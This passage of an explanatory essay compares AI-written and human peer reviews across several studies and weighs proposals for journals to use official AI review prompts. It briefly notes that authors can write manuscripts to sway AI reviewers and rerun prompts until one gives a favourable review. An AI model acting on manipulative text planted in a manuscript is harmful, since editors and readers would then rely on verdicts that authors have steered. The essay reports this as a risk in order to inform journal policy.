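Still, a reversed sentence is an easy error to catch. A reviewer who misunderstands a statistical method may write a page in which no sentence flatly contradicts the manuscript. If Claude's mistakes are more often of this subtle kind, the checker will miss more of them. The checker could also misread a table in the same way as Claude and approve the resulting claim. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the AAAI-26 conference in which organizers found that AI reviews misread some tables and equations.

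The 90 rechecked verdicts are the best protection against a shared misreading, but the sample is small. Three disagreements in 90 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 1% to 9%. A person who relied on the manuscript would also repeat the checker's mistake whenever the manuscript was wrong. Specialists in each paper's subject would be better judges and might reach a different result. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists found more incorrect criticisms in AI reviews than in those of the top-rated human reviewer.

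None of these problems seems large enough by itself to reverse a threefold difference, but several favor the AI, so the true gap in accuracy may well be smaller than 15.9% versus 5.5%. The evidence is strong that Claude misreported the contents of these manuscripts less often than the human experts did, but weaker on who was right about the research.

### Whether the AI invented its sources

Language models have often cited articles that do not exist, with plausible authors and titles. King and Worthington checked for this in the tuned reviews, which contained 651 references with a DOI or preprint number (standard identifiers for research articles). They looked up each reference in databases and found that all of them were real.

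新智元 reports that the researchers also checked whether a sample of the cited articles were relevant to the points Claude was making. Of the 100 citations they could judge, 99 were relevant.

None of the 651 references checked was invented, so the true rate for references with an identifier is probably below about 0.5%. The check excluded references without one, which are the most likely to be invented because a model that makes up an article may not supply a working number for it. Social scientists also cite many books and reports that lack identifiers. The tuned prompt's rule about links should have limited this problem.

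The source check did not cover the matched condition, in which Claude had to cite from memory and was more likely to invent a source. The claim audit would probably have missed an invented source too. If Claude had written that an imaginary 2019 article already made the author's argument, the manuscript would usually contain no evidence against this, so the audit would have counted the claim as unverifiable. An author who uses an AI reviewer without web search should therefore look up every reference it gives.

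## Why other comparisons reach different results

King and Worthington's AI reviews won almost every comparison, a more one-sided result than most other researchers have found recently. In other studies, AI reviews were better in some respects and worse in others, and in one study the papers' authors mostly preferred the human reviews. The judges were specialists in some studies and authors or editors in others, and they did not all judge the same thing.

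### Specialists who rated single criticisms

The most careful comparison is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating reviews of 82 papers. The papers, from the physical, biological and health sciences, had all appeared in *Nature* or its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The journals had published the human reviewers' reports, and the authors had posted their original manuscripts, so the AI models could review the same version as the humans. Each scientist rated reviews of papers in their own subfield.

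The researchers split the reviews into 2,960 individual criticisms. For each one, a scientist judged whether it was correct, then how significant it was, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A criticism got full marks if it was correct, highly significant and well supported. The scientists also picked the best and worst human review of each paper and said which AI reviews were at least as good as each of those two overall.

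| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms with full marks | Whole review at least as good as the top-rated human's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% | – |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% | 30.3% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the top-rated human, but its correct criticisms were more often important and well supported, so more of them got full marks. The other two models got full marks about as often as the top-rated human. All three models did worse when the scientists compared whole reviews.

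The scientists also wrote 260 comments about the AI reviewers' weaknesses, which the researchers sorted into 16 kinds. The most common, with 54 comments, was not knowing a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for leaving out details needed to reproduce the analysis. A specialist replied that researchers at CERN keep that information internally and that nobody expects them to publish it. Another 37 comments were about AI reviewers saying something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 complained that an air-quality paper had not corrected for a known bias, although the paper described the correction and gave its equation.

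The AI reviewers did well at laborious checking. The scientists praised the AI reviewers' statistical and methodological rigor in 45 comments and their reading of the submitted code in 28. One scientist was impressed by the code checks and admitted to not doing them regularly because they take so long.

The AI reviewers also repeated each other. When the researchers paired criticisms from two AI reviewers of the same paper, about 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. This fits the excessive agreement that Baumann and colleagues found at a machine-learning conference. It also suggests that King and Worthington's comparison of single reviews favored the AI more than a comparison of panels would have, because a second human review usually adds more new points than a second AI review.

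### Authors and committee members

The organizers of AAAI-26, the conference that added an AI review to every paper, surveyed its authors and committee members. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human reviews. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from −2 to 2.

The AI reviews had better average ratings on six of nine criteria. They led by 0.67 points on identifying technical errors, 0.61 on raising points that the respondent hadn't considered, and 0.48 on thoroughness. Respondents rated them worse for dwelling on minor issues (by 0.38 points), containing technical errors of their own (0.22) and making unhelpful suggestions (0.11). The most frequent complaint in the written comments specific to the trial was poor judgment of a paper's novelty and importance.

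Committee members were divided on whether the AI could replace a human reviewer. About 47% agreed that it found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Respondents knew which reviews came from the AI, and they chose whether to answer. People at an AI conference may also be unusually favorable toward AI reviews. Before the trial, 58% of respondents expected them to be useful.

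Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026), in *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, got results less favorable to AI in a study of life scientists. Their participants had already received human reviews from Review Commons, a service that reviews preprints without deciding whether to publish them. Each then got a review of the same manuscript from an AI tool called qed, and 109 authors rated both on seven qualities. They rated the human reviews higher on five, including insight and use of evidence, and rated the two kinds of review about equally on clarity and politeness.

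These authors also knew which review was which. Mastboim and Rechavi founded qed and Lemberger manages Review Commons, so they had interests on both sides. More importantly, they compared one AI review with the combined comments of typically three people. In the Nature-family papers, only about 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review. If the same is true here and the overlaps are independent, three reviewers together raise about 2.3 times as many different points as one (1 + 0.74 + 0.74²). An AI review could therefore be better than each of the three human reviews but worse than all three combined.

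The order of the reviews may have mattered too. The authors saw the AI review after the human ones, so they had already read any good point that both made.

### Editors

*AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 77 human reviews with 41 generated by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The reviews covered 40 manuscripts submitted to a cardiology journal, which had accepted half and rejected half. Two investigators rewrote all the reviews in one format to hide signs of AI writing, and two editors then scored them without knowing their source. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4.

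Zancanaro and colleagues focused mainly on whether a review's recommendation matched the journal's decision. The AI's recommendation matched for 27 of 40 papers (67.5%), and the human reviewers' majority recommendation matched for 23 of the 32 papers that had one (71.9%). That is too few papers to establish that the AI is "non-inferior", as they call it. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from the AI being 26 percentage points worse to 17 points better.

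This measure also has one bias toward the human reviews and one toward the AI reviews. The journal's editors had read the human reviews before deciding, which would make their decisions more likely to agree with those reviews. The AI models worked in "deep research" mode, which searches the web, and all 40 papers have since been published somewhere, so a model could have found a published version and seen which journal had accepted it.

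An editor also preferred AI reviews in a small medical study. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues reported preliminary results for five submissions to the BMJ, with 25 AI reviews and 10 human ones. The editor rated how well the reviews identified strengths and weaknesses on a five-point scale. The AI reviews averaged 4.1 and the human reviews 2.7. With one editor and five papers, this finding is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the cardiology result and the judgments of the three editors in the Harvard study.

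### Comparing what the reviews contain

Researchers can also compare the points that each review makes instead of asking which review is better. Fichtl and colleagues did this and found that GPT-5 covered more of the human reviewers' concerns, but this advantage largely disappeared once they corrected for the length of its reviews. For the conference papers, GPT-5's reviews averaged about 3,400 words, compared with 450 for the human reviews.

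To correct for the number of points, the researchers calculated how many human concerns the AI would have covered, on average, with only as many points as a typical human reviewer raised. This calculation assumes that those points are a random sample of the AI's points. A model told to give only its ten most important criticisms might do better than a random ten, particularly since GPT-5 raised 46% of the human concerns classed as essential and only 12% of the minor ones. The result therefore shows that GPT-5's wide coverage came mostly from making many points, but not how good a short GPT-5 review would be.

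Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok, who compared human and AI review reports in the *Postgraduate Medical Journal*, were more negative about AI. They concluded that it can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgment and awareness of context.

### The comparisons side by side

| Comparison | Papers | AI reviewer | Who or what judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Worthington | 124, social science | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 and three former editors | AI far ahead |
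| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | 82, natural and health sciences | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro | 45 specialists | GPT-5.2 ahead on single criticisms, about level with the best human on whole reviews |
| *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* | 22,977, AI research | A multi-stage system | Authors and committee members | AI ahead on six of nine criteria |
| Lemberger and colleagues | Life science preprints | qed v1.0 | 109 authors | Humans ahead on five of seven qualities |
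| Zancanaro and colleagues | 40, cardiology | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini | Two editors | AI ahead on quality, no clear difference on verdicts |
| Fichtl and colleagues | 81, mostly machine learning | GPT-5, Qwen3, Llama 4 | An AI model that matched concerns | GPT-5 level with humans at equal length |

These studies differ in so many ways that comparing their headline results can't show which difference mattered. Studies that changed one thing and kept the rest the same provide better evidence.

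### Single criticisms and whole reviews

There is good evidence that scoring individual criticisms and judging whole reviews can give different results, because the same 45 scientists judged the same reviews both ways. GPT-5.2 had a larger share of criticisms with full marks than the top-rated human, but its whole review was at least as good as that human's on only about half the papers.

The results probably differ because of the number of criticisms in each review. The researchers limited each AI review to five, while the human reviewers had no limit and averaged about nine. Criticisms from the top-rated human reviewers received full marks 544 times, compared with 259 times for GPT-5.2 (papers rated by two scientists are counted twice). An author would therefore have found about twice as many excellent points in the best human review as in GPT-5.2's, along with more weak ones.

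The same researchers later tested a newer model, GPT-5.4. It raised 27% of the best human criticisms when limited to five criticisms of its own and 42% when limited to 15, and the quality of its criticisms did not fall with the higher limit.

As far as their published instructions show, King and Worthington set no such limit, so Claude could win on the number of good points as well as their quality. This probably explains a fair part of the difference between the two studies, but it can't explain all of it, because Claude also won all 44 Harvard pairs in which the two reviews had similar word counts.

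### Who judges

AI judges seem to rate AI reviews more generously than specialists do. The Nature-family researchers built a benchmark in which an AI model rates criticisms in place of the scientists. The model gave full marks to 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, compared with 60% from the scientists. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 75% and 53%. The benchmark used 78 papers instead of 82, and its reviews may not be exactly the ones the scientists read, but those differences are unlikely to account for the 29-point gap for GPT-5.2.

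In a separate check, AI models agreed with the scientists' individual ratings about as often as the scientists agreed with each other. A judge with that level of agreement can still be too generous, because an agreement rate doesn't show whether the disagreements mostly go in one direction. This is a reason to put more weight on the Harvard editors, who chose the AI review 26 times out of 30, than on the AI judge's perfect record.

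Among human judges, the pattern is less clear. Li concludes that AI reviews are generally not better "when you ask the authors or the reviewers". The results of Lemberger and colleagues fit that conclusion, but the AAAI-26 respondents were mostly favorable, and authors were more favorable than committee members. Editors preferred the AI reviews in all three studies that asked them, though those studies included only six editors in total.

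Authors may judge reviews differently because they have to do the work. In the reviews that Fichtl and colleagues analyzed, 61% of GPT-5's recommendations were for new experiments or analyses, compared with 36% of the human reviewers'. Humans more often asked for a clearer explanation or a change to the text. An editor may see a request for three more analyses as thorough, while the author may see it as a month of extra work. Li accepts that authors may prefer reviews that require less work, but thinks a long review that misses the central scientific issues is far worse. Authors might also like AI reviews less if they had to answer every comment, as they usually must at a journal, but Li points out that no study has tested AI reviews under that condition.

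Some of the disagreement between human judges may be due to chance. The Harvard editors judged only ten different pairs, so their true rate of preferring the AI review could be as low as 50% or 60%. GPT-5.2's whole reviews were at least as good as the lowest-rated human's on 73% of the Nature-family papers and the top-rated human's on 49%, so its rate against a typical reviewer was probably somewhere in between. The AI reviews' advantage could be quite similar in the two studies.

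### The quality of the human reviews

The choice of human reviewer can greatly change the result. Replacing the top-rated human with the lowest-rated one raised GPT-5.2's rate by 25 percentage points. Part of that increase is automatic, because the scientists who picked the best and worst reviews also compared them with the AI's. GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct less often than the top-rated human's but more often than the lowest-rated human's. This may help explain why King and Worthington found fewer incorrect claims in the AI reviews, while the specialists found more in the AI reviews than in the best human's.

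The quality of the human reviews doesn't explain the Harvard result as a whole. If better human reviews are harder for an AI to outperform, and rapidPeer's were among the best available, King and Worthington should have found a smaller AI advantage than other researchers did. AAAI-26 had to recruit a committee nearly three times as large as the year before, which probably brought in many inexperienced reviewers, yet the AI's advantage there was more mixed than in the Harvard study.

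The rapidPeer reviews may have been less exceptional than King and Worthington believe. Or selection may matter more than pay and good instructions. A top-rated reviewer in the Nature-family study was usually the best of three, chosen after the reviews were in, whereas most rapidPeer papers had one reviewer, chosen beforehand. The best of three ordinary reviews may well be better than a single review by a well-paid expert. Both explanations are conjecture, because nobody has compared the two kinds of review directly.

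### The model's age and the system around it

The less favorable results may be due to older models, since newer ones are better at many tasks. In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, a study of ophthalmology manuscripts, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini mostly recommended revisions rather than outright acceptance or rejection. In the cardiology study, the AI recommended rejection in 17 of 41 reviews. But the two studies also used different instructions and papers, so the age of the models may not explain this difference.

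Other evidence goes against this explanation. The models in the BMJ study included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which are much older than Opus 4.8, and an editor already preferred their reviews. On the Nature-family researchers' benchmark, newer versions did no better overall than the ones they replaced. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.5 and Opus 4.5 scored 50.9 on a measure that combines the quality of a model's criticisms with how many of the best human criticisms it also made. GPT-5.4 scored 41.4, below GPT-5.2's 47.4. The benchmark gives no credit for good points that every human missed, so its scores may not reflect some progress.

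Results also depend on how the model is set up. The AAAI-26 system checked each paper in five stages, wrote a review, criticized its own draft and revised it. Its developers tested it on 783 papers after inserting an error into each. The full system found 64% of the errors, while a model given a single prompt found 43%. A study that uses a simple prompt can therefore understate what AI reviewers can do, however new the model is.

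No published comparison has had specialists judge Opus 4.8's reviews. The model may be good enough to beat a paper's best human reviewer regularly, but the evidence so far does not show that a few months of progress would take AI from a close result to winning every time.

### Judging a criticism and judging a paper

Some results only seem to conflict because researchers use the word "significance" for different things. The 45 specialists rated how much each criticism mattered to the paper, and they found AI reviewers' correct criticisms more significant than those of the top-rated humans. At AAAI-26, respondents complained that AI reviewers were poor judges of significance, but they meant how much a paper mattered to its field.

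*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* offers some evidence for that split. The researchers had GPT-4o score papers from leading finance conferences and checked which ones a top-three finance journal published within two years. Scores for correctness and clear writing helped predict publication, while scores for originality and significance did not. The newer GPT-5 showed the same pattern.

The evidence is weaker than it appears, because only about 18 of the 276 papers (6.5%) were published in those journals in time. The conferences had also already selected papers that seemed important, which leaves less variation for a model to detect. But if the split is real, it helps explain why Claude did so well at Harvard, where the task was to help authors rather than judge a paper's importance.

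### The field

Differences between fields are the least tested explanation. Specialists most often complain that AI reviewers don't know a field's norms, which suggests that AI would do worse where those norms are mostly unwritten. Laboratory sciences may have more unwritten norms than quantitative social science, where much of the method is in the text and the statistics. This difference would favor the AI in the Harvard study, but social scientists have unwritten norms too, and nobody has measured which fields have more.

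Fichtl and colleagues found that GPT-5 raised only 33% of the human reviewers' concerns about the *Nature Communications* papers, compared with 52% for the conference papers. Agreement between human reviewers was also about half as high for the journal papers, at 14%, so GPT-5 still had the higher rate before the correction for length. The researchers had picked *Nature Communications* papers with machine-learning terms in their titles, so the difference probably has more to do with how the journal and the conference organize their reviews than with the subject of the papers.

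To isolate the effect of a paper's field, researchers would have to use the same model, instructions and kind of judge on papers from several disciplines. The Nature-family study comes closest, with 38 papers in the physical sciences, 30 in the biological sciences and 14 in the health sciences, but it includes no social science papers.

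## What the authors propose for journals, and the objections

King and Worthington found that AI writes better reviews than humans, and they discuss how journals could respond.

### An official prompt and a letter

One of their options is for journals to require authors to submit an AI review with each paper. In Turner's description, the journal would publish an official review prompt. The author would use it to have an AI model review the manuscript, then revise the paper and repeat this as often as they like. They would then submit the paper, the final AI review and a letter about any remaining questions or disagreements with the AI. The editor would read these alongside a second AI review, generated from a prompt the journal keeps private. The editor could call in human reviewers for hard cases and would make the final decision.

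The private prompt makes it harder for authors to game the system. AI reviews vary between runs, so an author could rerun the official prompt on an unchanged paper until it produced a favorable review. If a weak paper had a 10% chance of a favorable review each time, 20 independent runs would have an 88% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). Authors can't do this with a prompt they haven't seen. But if the private prompt applies very different standards from the official one, authors will have spent weeks meeting the wrong standards. If the standards are nearly the same, a paper revised to satisfy the official prompt will usually satisfy the private one too. Authors can also write manuscripts to sway AI reviewers, and *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports that this is not hard.

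One advantage of this option is that authors upload their own work. Publishers that forbid reviewers to share manuscripts with AI tools do so mainly to protect authors, and authors are free to share their own drafts. The journal would still need a secure arrangement for the editor's private review.

According to Turner, the plan is close to a half-serious proposal by Paul Bloom, the journal editor who had suggested comparing human and AI reviews. Bloom had Claude review a paper of his that he had already submitted to a leading cognitive science journal. The review recommended against publication and called for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had seen it before submitting. Turner advises authors to have an AI review their papers now, without waiting for journals, and to draft the reply they would give a human reviewer who raised the same points.

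Private use of AI by authors before submission is the easiest step to defend. Authors can ignore bad advice, so the AI only has to be useful often enough to be worth the time spent reading its comments. The life scientists surveyed by Lemberger and colleagues overwhelmingly preferred using AI to check their own work before submission to using it to replace human reviewers.

### The expected gains and the named harms

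King and Worthington write that AI reviewing could speed up publication, improve its quality, "reduce adversarial interactions", and make the process more pleasant for editors, reviewers, authors and readers. They also expect it to advance science. Conflict would presumably fall because authors would settle most criticisms in private, using a program, before any rival read the paper.

EconoTimes reports that King and Worthington are also concerned that widespread use of AI could narrow research perspectives and concentrate influence among a few AI providers. The study measured none of these gains or harms, and King and Worthington state that they did not measure "the collective consequences of switching to AI reviewing".

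Speed is the most certain gain, because an AI model can write a review in minutes. Turner's paper on AI in peer review spent more than six months under review. Turner and two co-authors returned their revision in less than a week, but at least one reviewer was then unavailable or unresponsive.

Growing submission numbers make the delays worse. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) reports that TMLR, a machine-learning journal, used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives that many every 19 days, an increase from about 8 a day to 26. With too few reviewers, decisions become more random, which encourages people to submit sloppy papers in the hope of getting lucky. Those papers then take up even more of the reviewers' time. TMLR has announced a quota on submissions per author.

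A quota directly limits the number of papers, whereas AI reviewing lets a journal process more of them. Authors may submit even more if decisions come faster and they can use AI to write the letter as well as the paper. King's hope of a week-and-a-half process would then depend on how many papers one editor can judge properly in that time.

### From better advice to publication decisions

The Harvard study compared reviews as advice to authors, so it gives journals little basis for letting AI decide what to publish. Turner accepts AI for advising authors but wants an accountable person to make publication decisions, with help from human reviewers that person trusts. The researcher interviewed in Stanford HAI's *AI’s growing role as scientific peer reviewer* divides the work similarly. In the researcher's view, AI is strongest on points anyone can check, such as a number in a table that doesn't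 match the text, and weaker on a paper's novelty and significance, where its opinions can border on flattery.

King and Worthington can reply that the editor still makes the decision in their option, which formally meets Turner's demand. Meeting it in practice depends on how much the editor does beyond reading the AI's verdict. An editor who receives 26 new papers a day, with two AI reviews of each, will be tempted to follow the reviews, and would then be accountable for decisions that a model had effectively made.

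It is also unclear how the editor would recognize a hard case. A case is obviously hard if the AI reviews disagree or the author's letter disputes a major criticism. But a paper can look easy because the AI has missed its worst problem, and a second AI review will often miss it too, since AI reviewers tend to agree with each other much more than people do. A journal could reduce this risk by also sending a random sample of the apparently easy papers to human reviewers. If they often found serious problems, the editor would know the system was sorting papers badly.

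The change of purpose may also affect how people use the reviews. Kelkar (2026), in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*, expects AI review to help science when people use it cooperatively and harm it when they use it against each other. As an example of harmful use, Kelkar describes an anonymous post about the work of the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. Its author had two AI agents try to replicate their papers and a third check the results, then announced problems without sharing the data or code. When the economist Tyler Cowen publicized the post, Zucman accused him of a hit job. Kelkar thinks nobody learned anything from the fight, and fears that papers and replications will pile up endlessly unless scientific publishing changes.

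RapidPeer is about as cooperative as reviewing gets, because the reviewer is there to help and can't reject the paper. In the official-prompt option, the AI's role is cooperative while the author revises but less so once the editor reads the final review. An author who would have welcomed a harsh review in private therefore has a reason to get rid of it. Authors may use the reviews less honestly than they would if nobody else saw them, though this doesn't make the option a bad one.

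### Having to answer the AI

Li objects most to making authors respond to AI reviews, and worries much less about optional AI reviews. Journals usually require authors to answer every comment, and Li has seen AI produce more than 30 bullet points on a single paper. Li considers peer review a social process in which "human emotions matter as much as the science", and imagines the despair of authors who must answer such a list.

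The official-prompt option makes an AI review compulsory, so Li's objection applies to it. The best reply is that authors would do most of the work in their own time before submitting, and the letter would cover only what was still in dispute. A journal could also use its prompt to limit the review to five criticisms, as the researchers did in the study of *Nature*-family papers.

A limit of five criticisms doesn't help much if each new run produces five different ones. The journal would need a rule for when authors may stop, such as one official review before revision and one after it. It would also need to let authors dismiss a trivial point with a single sentence. With those rules, answering the AI might take less work than answering three human reviewers, but without them it could easily take more. Nobody knows which is more likely in the absence of a trial at a real journal.

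Li concludes that science needs expert reviews written without any influence from AI, but doubts that bans can secure them. AI reviews are already common, and a reviewer can always claim to have used AI only to polish the text. Li would let editors discard a review if they strongly suspect it was written entirely by AI. Li also suggests that journals could have AI comment automatically on human reviews, citing research by Thakkar and colleagues in which such feedback helped reviewers. The comments would go to the reviewers, so authors would have no AI criticisms to answer.

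### Narrower research and dependence on a few companies

Critics often worry that AI reviewers will favor conventional work. Nesseler (2026) predicts this in *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, but also calls it unacceptable for authors to wait half a year for reports that their own AI could have written in seconds.

*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) contains a mathematical model of how this could happen. Some researchers do original work, while others write with AI and repeat its answer. An AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with it. It accepts a dissenting paper with probability *r*, whether the paper is right or wrong. Let *s* be the share of papers written with AI and *q* the share of original papers that reach the right answer.

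Suppose that a question has two possible answers, the AI has the wrong one, and readers rely on a summary that follows the majority of accepted papers. The accepted papers with the right answer amount to *r*(1 − *s*)*q* of all submissions. Those with the wrong answer amount to 1 − (1 − *s*)*q*, because the referee accepts them all. The right answer therefore wins only if

*s* < 1 − 1/(*q*(1 + *r*)).

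If 80% of original papers are right and the referee accepts all dissent (*r* = 1), the summary can correct the AI's mistake as long as fewer than 37.5% of papers are written with AI. If the referee accepts half of the dissenting papers, the limit falls to about 17%. Below *r* = 0.25, the mistake remains even if nobody writes with AI, because the referee rejects too many correct papers.

The model is useful for showing how a filter can hide an error from everyone, but its referee is probably worse than a real one. It never rejects a paper that agrees with it, and good evidence persuades it no more often than bad evidence. Human reviewers also reject dissent, and King and Worthington list "resistance to heterodox findings" among the known faults of the present system. Showing that AI would narrow research would require evidence that its *r* is lower than that of human reviewers, and nobody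 has measured this.

Even if AI and human reviewers are equally good, dependence on a few AI providers could also narrow research without any company intending it. Suppose three journals each have a 50% chance of accepting a correct but unpopular paper. If their reviewers judge independently, the paper has an 87.5% chance of being accepted by at least one (1 − 0.5³). If all three journals use the same model and it always gives the same verdict, the chance stays at 50%. The true difference would be smaller, because human reviewers aren't fully independent and models aren't perfectly consistent.

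Journals could choose different models and prompts. That would help less if the models share most of their preferences, as the similar reviews by GPT and Claude at a machine-learning conference suggest. Keeping some human reviewers is probably a better safeguard.

### What peer review is for

Erz agrees that AI models are excellent reviewers and has used them for years to find remaining problems in a paper before colleagues see it, but thinks King and Worthington are wrong about peer review. Erz reads their paper as implying that humans needn't review at all if AI does it more efficiently, which raises the question of what science is about. Erz partly sides with those who say that peer review must remain human work. This objection concerns the purpose of reviewing rather than the quality of the reviews, so a higher win rate would not answer it.

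Times Higher Education's *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review* makes a similar argument. It describes science as "a culture of argument" in which researchers expose their claims to peers who may not be persuaded. It says AI models don't belong to this community and "cannot be embarrassed to be wrong". On this view, a journal that replaces human reviewers loses something even if every author gets better advice.

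The history of peer review partly answers this objection. Kelkar notes that peer review is fairly recent and that natural philosophers did science without it for about three centuries, often through scientific societies. Munger, in *Peer Review 2027*, dates universal outside review to the postwar United States, where it arose more or less by accident. If science was a culture of argument long before then, it can presumably remain one even with a different review process at journals. Researchers would still argue at conferences and in print.

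But those earlier researchers had far fewer papers to read. Today, peer review gives most papers at least one careful reader outside the author's circle, and an obscure paper may have no other. If AI handles all the easy cases, many papers could be published without any expert having read them closely. King and Worthington's option reduces this loss only to the extent that editors call in human reviewers.

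The loss may also matter more in some fields than in others. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS, 2026) forbids referees from using AI to formulate a report and from sharing any part of a manuscript with it. Its policy describes philosophy as a discipline "conducted by persons, for persons" that aims at understanding rather than merely at producing truths. A medical journal checking whether a drug works may reasonably care more about catching errors than about whether a person or an AI catches them.

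### What journals allow now, and how they could test a change

Journals' current rules on AI in peer review differ even within a single field. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, the *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft reports with AI if they check the facts and take responsibility for the report. The *Journal of Financial Economics* comes under Elsevier's ban on sharing manuscripts with AI tools. PREreview, a site where people publish reviews of preprints, expects people to write all its reviews. Sansing (2026) explains in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* that the site is revising its policy because some users don't declare their use of AI and others declare it but post several reviews very quickly.

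BJPS calls its policy precautionary and expects to change it. The journal assumes that being too strict is less risky than being too permissive, which is reasonable if it can still find enough good referees. A journal that can't find them already takes risks by relying on hurried reviews or making authors wait for months. Munger also wants to keep humans in charge of social science, but argues that this will require changing the system, which can't survive if even a few authors greatly increase their output. Munger's plan sets different standards for reviewers' and authors' use of AI.

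*Fighting Fire with Fire* uses a mathematical model of journal operations to compare journals with and without AI. It identifies conditions under which AI would make decisions faster and more accurate, but concludes that journals would need to experiment substantially with several designs before settling on one.

A journal could begin with the trial proposed in Times Higher Education's *AI peer review needs to be peer-reviewed*. Human and AI reviewers would assess the same submissions in parallel, and the humans would see the AI's review only after finishing their own. The journal could then find out how often the AI review would have changed the editor's decision, and whether human and AI reviewers disagree most about unusual papers. The AI would not affect any decisions during the trial, provided that the editor made them before reading its reviews.
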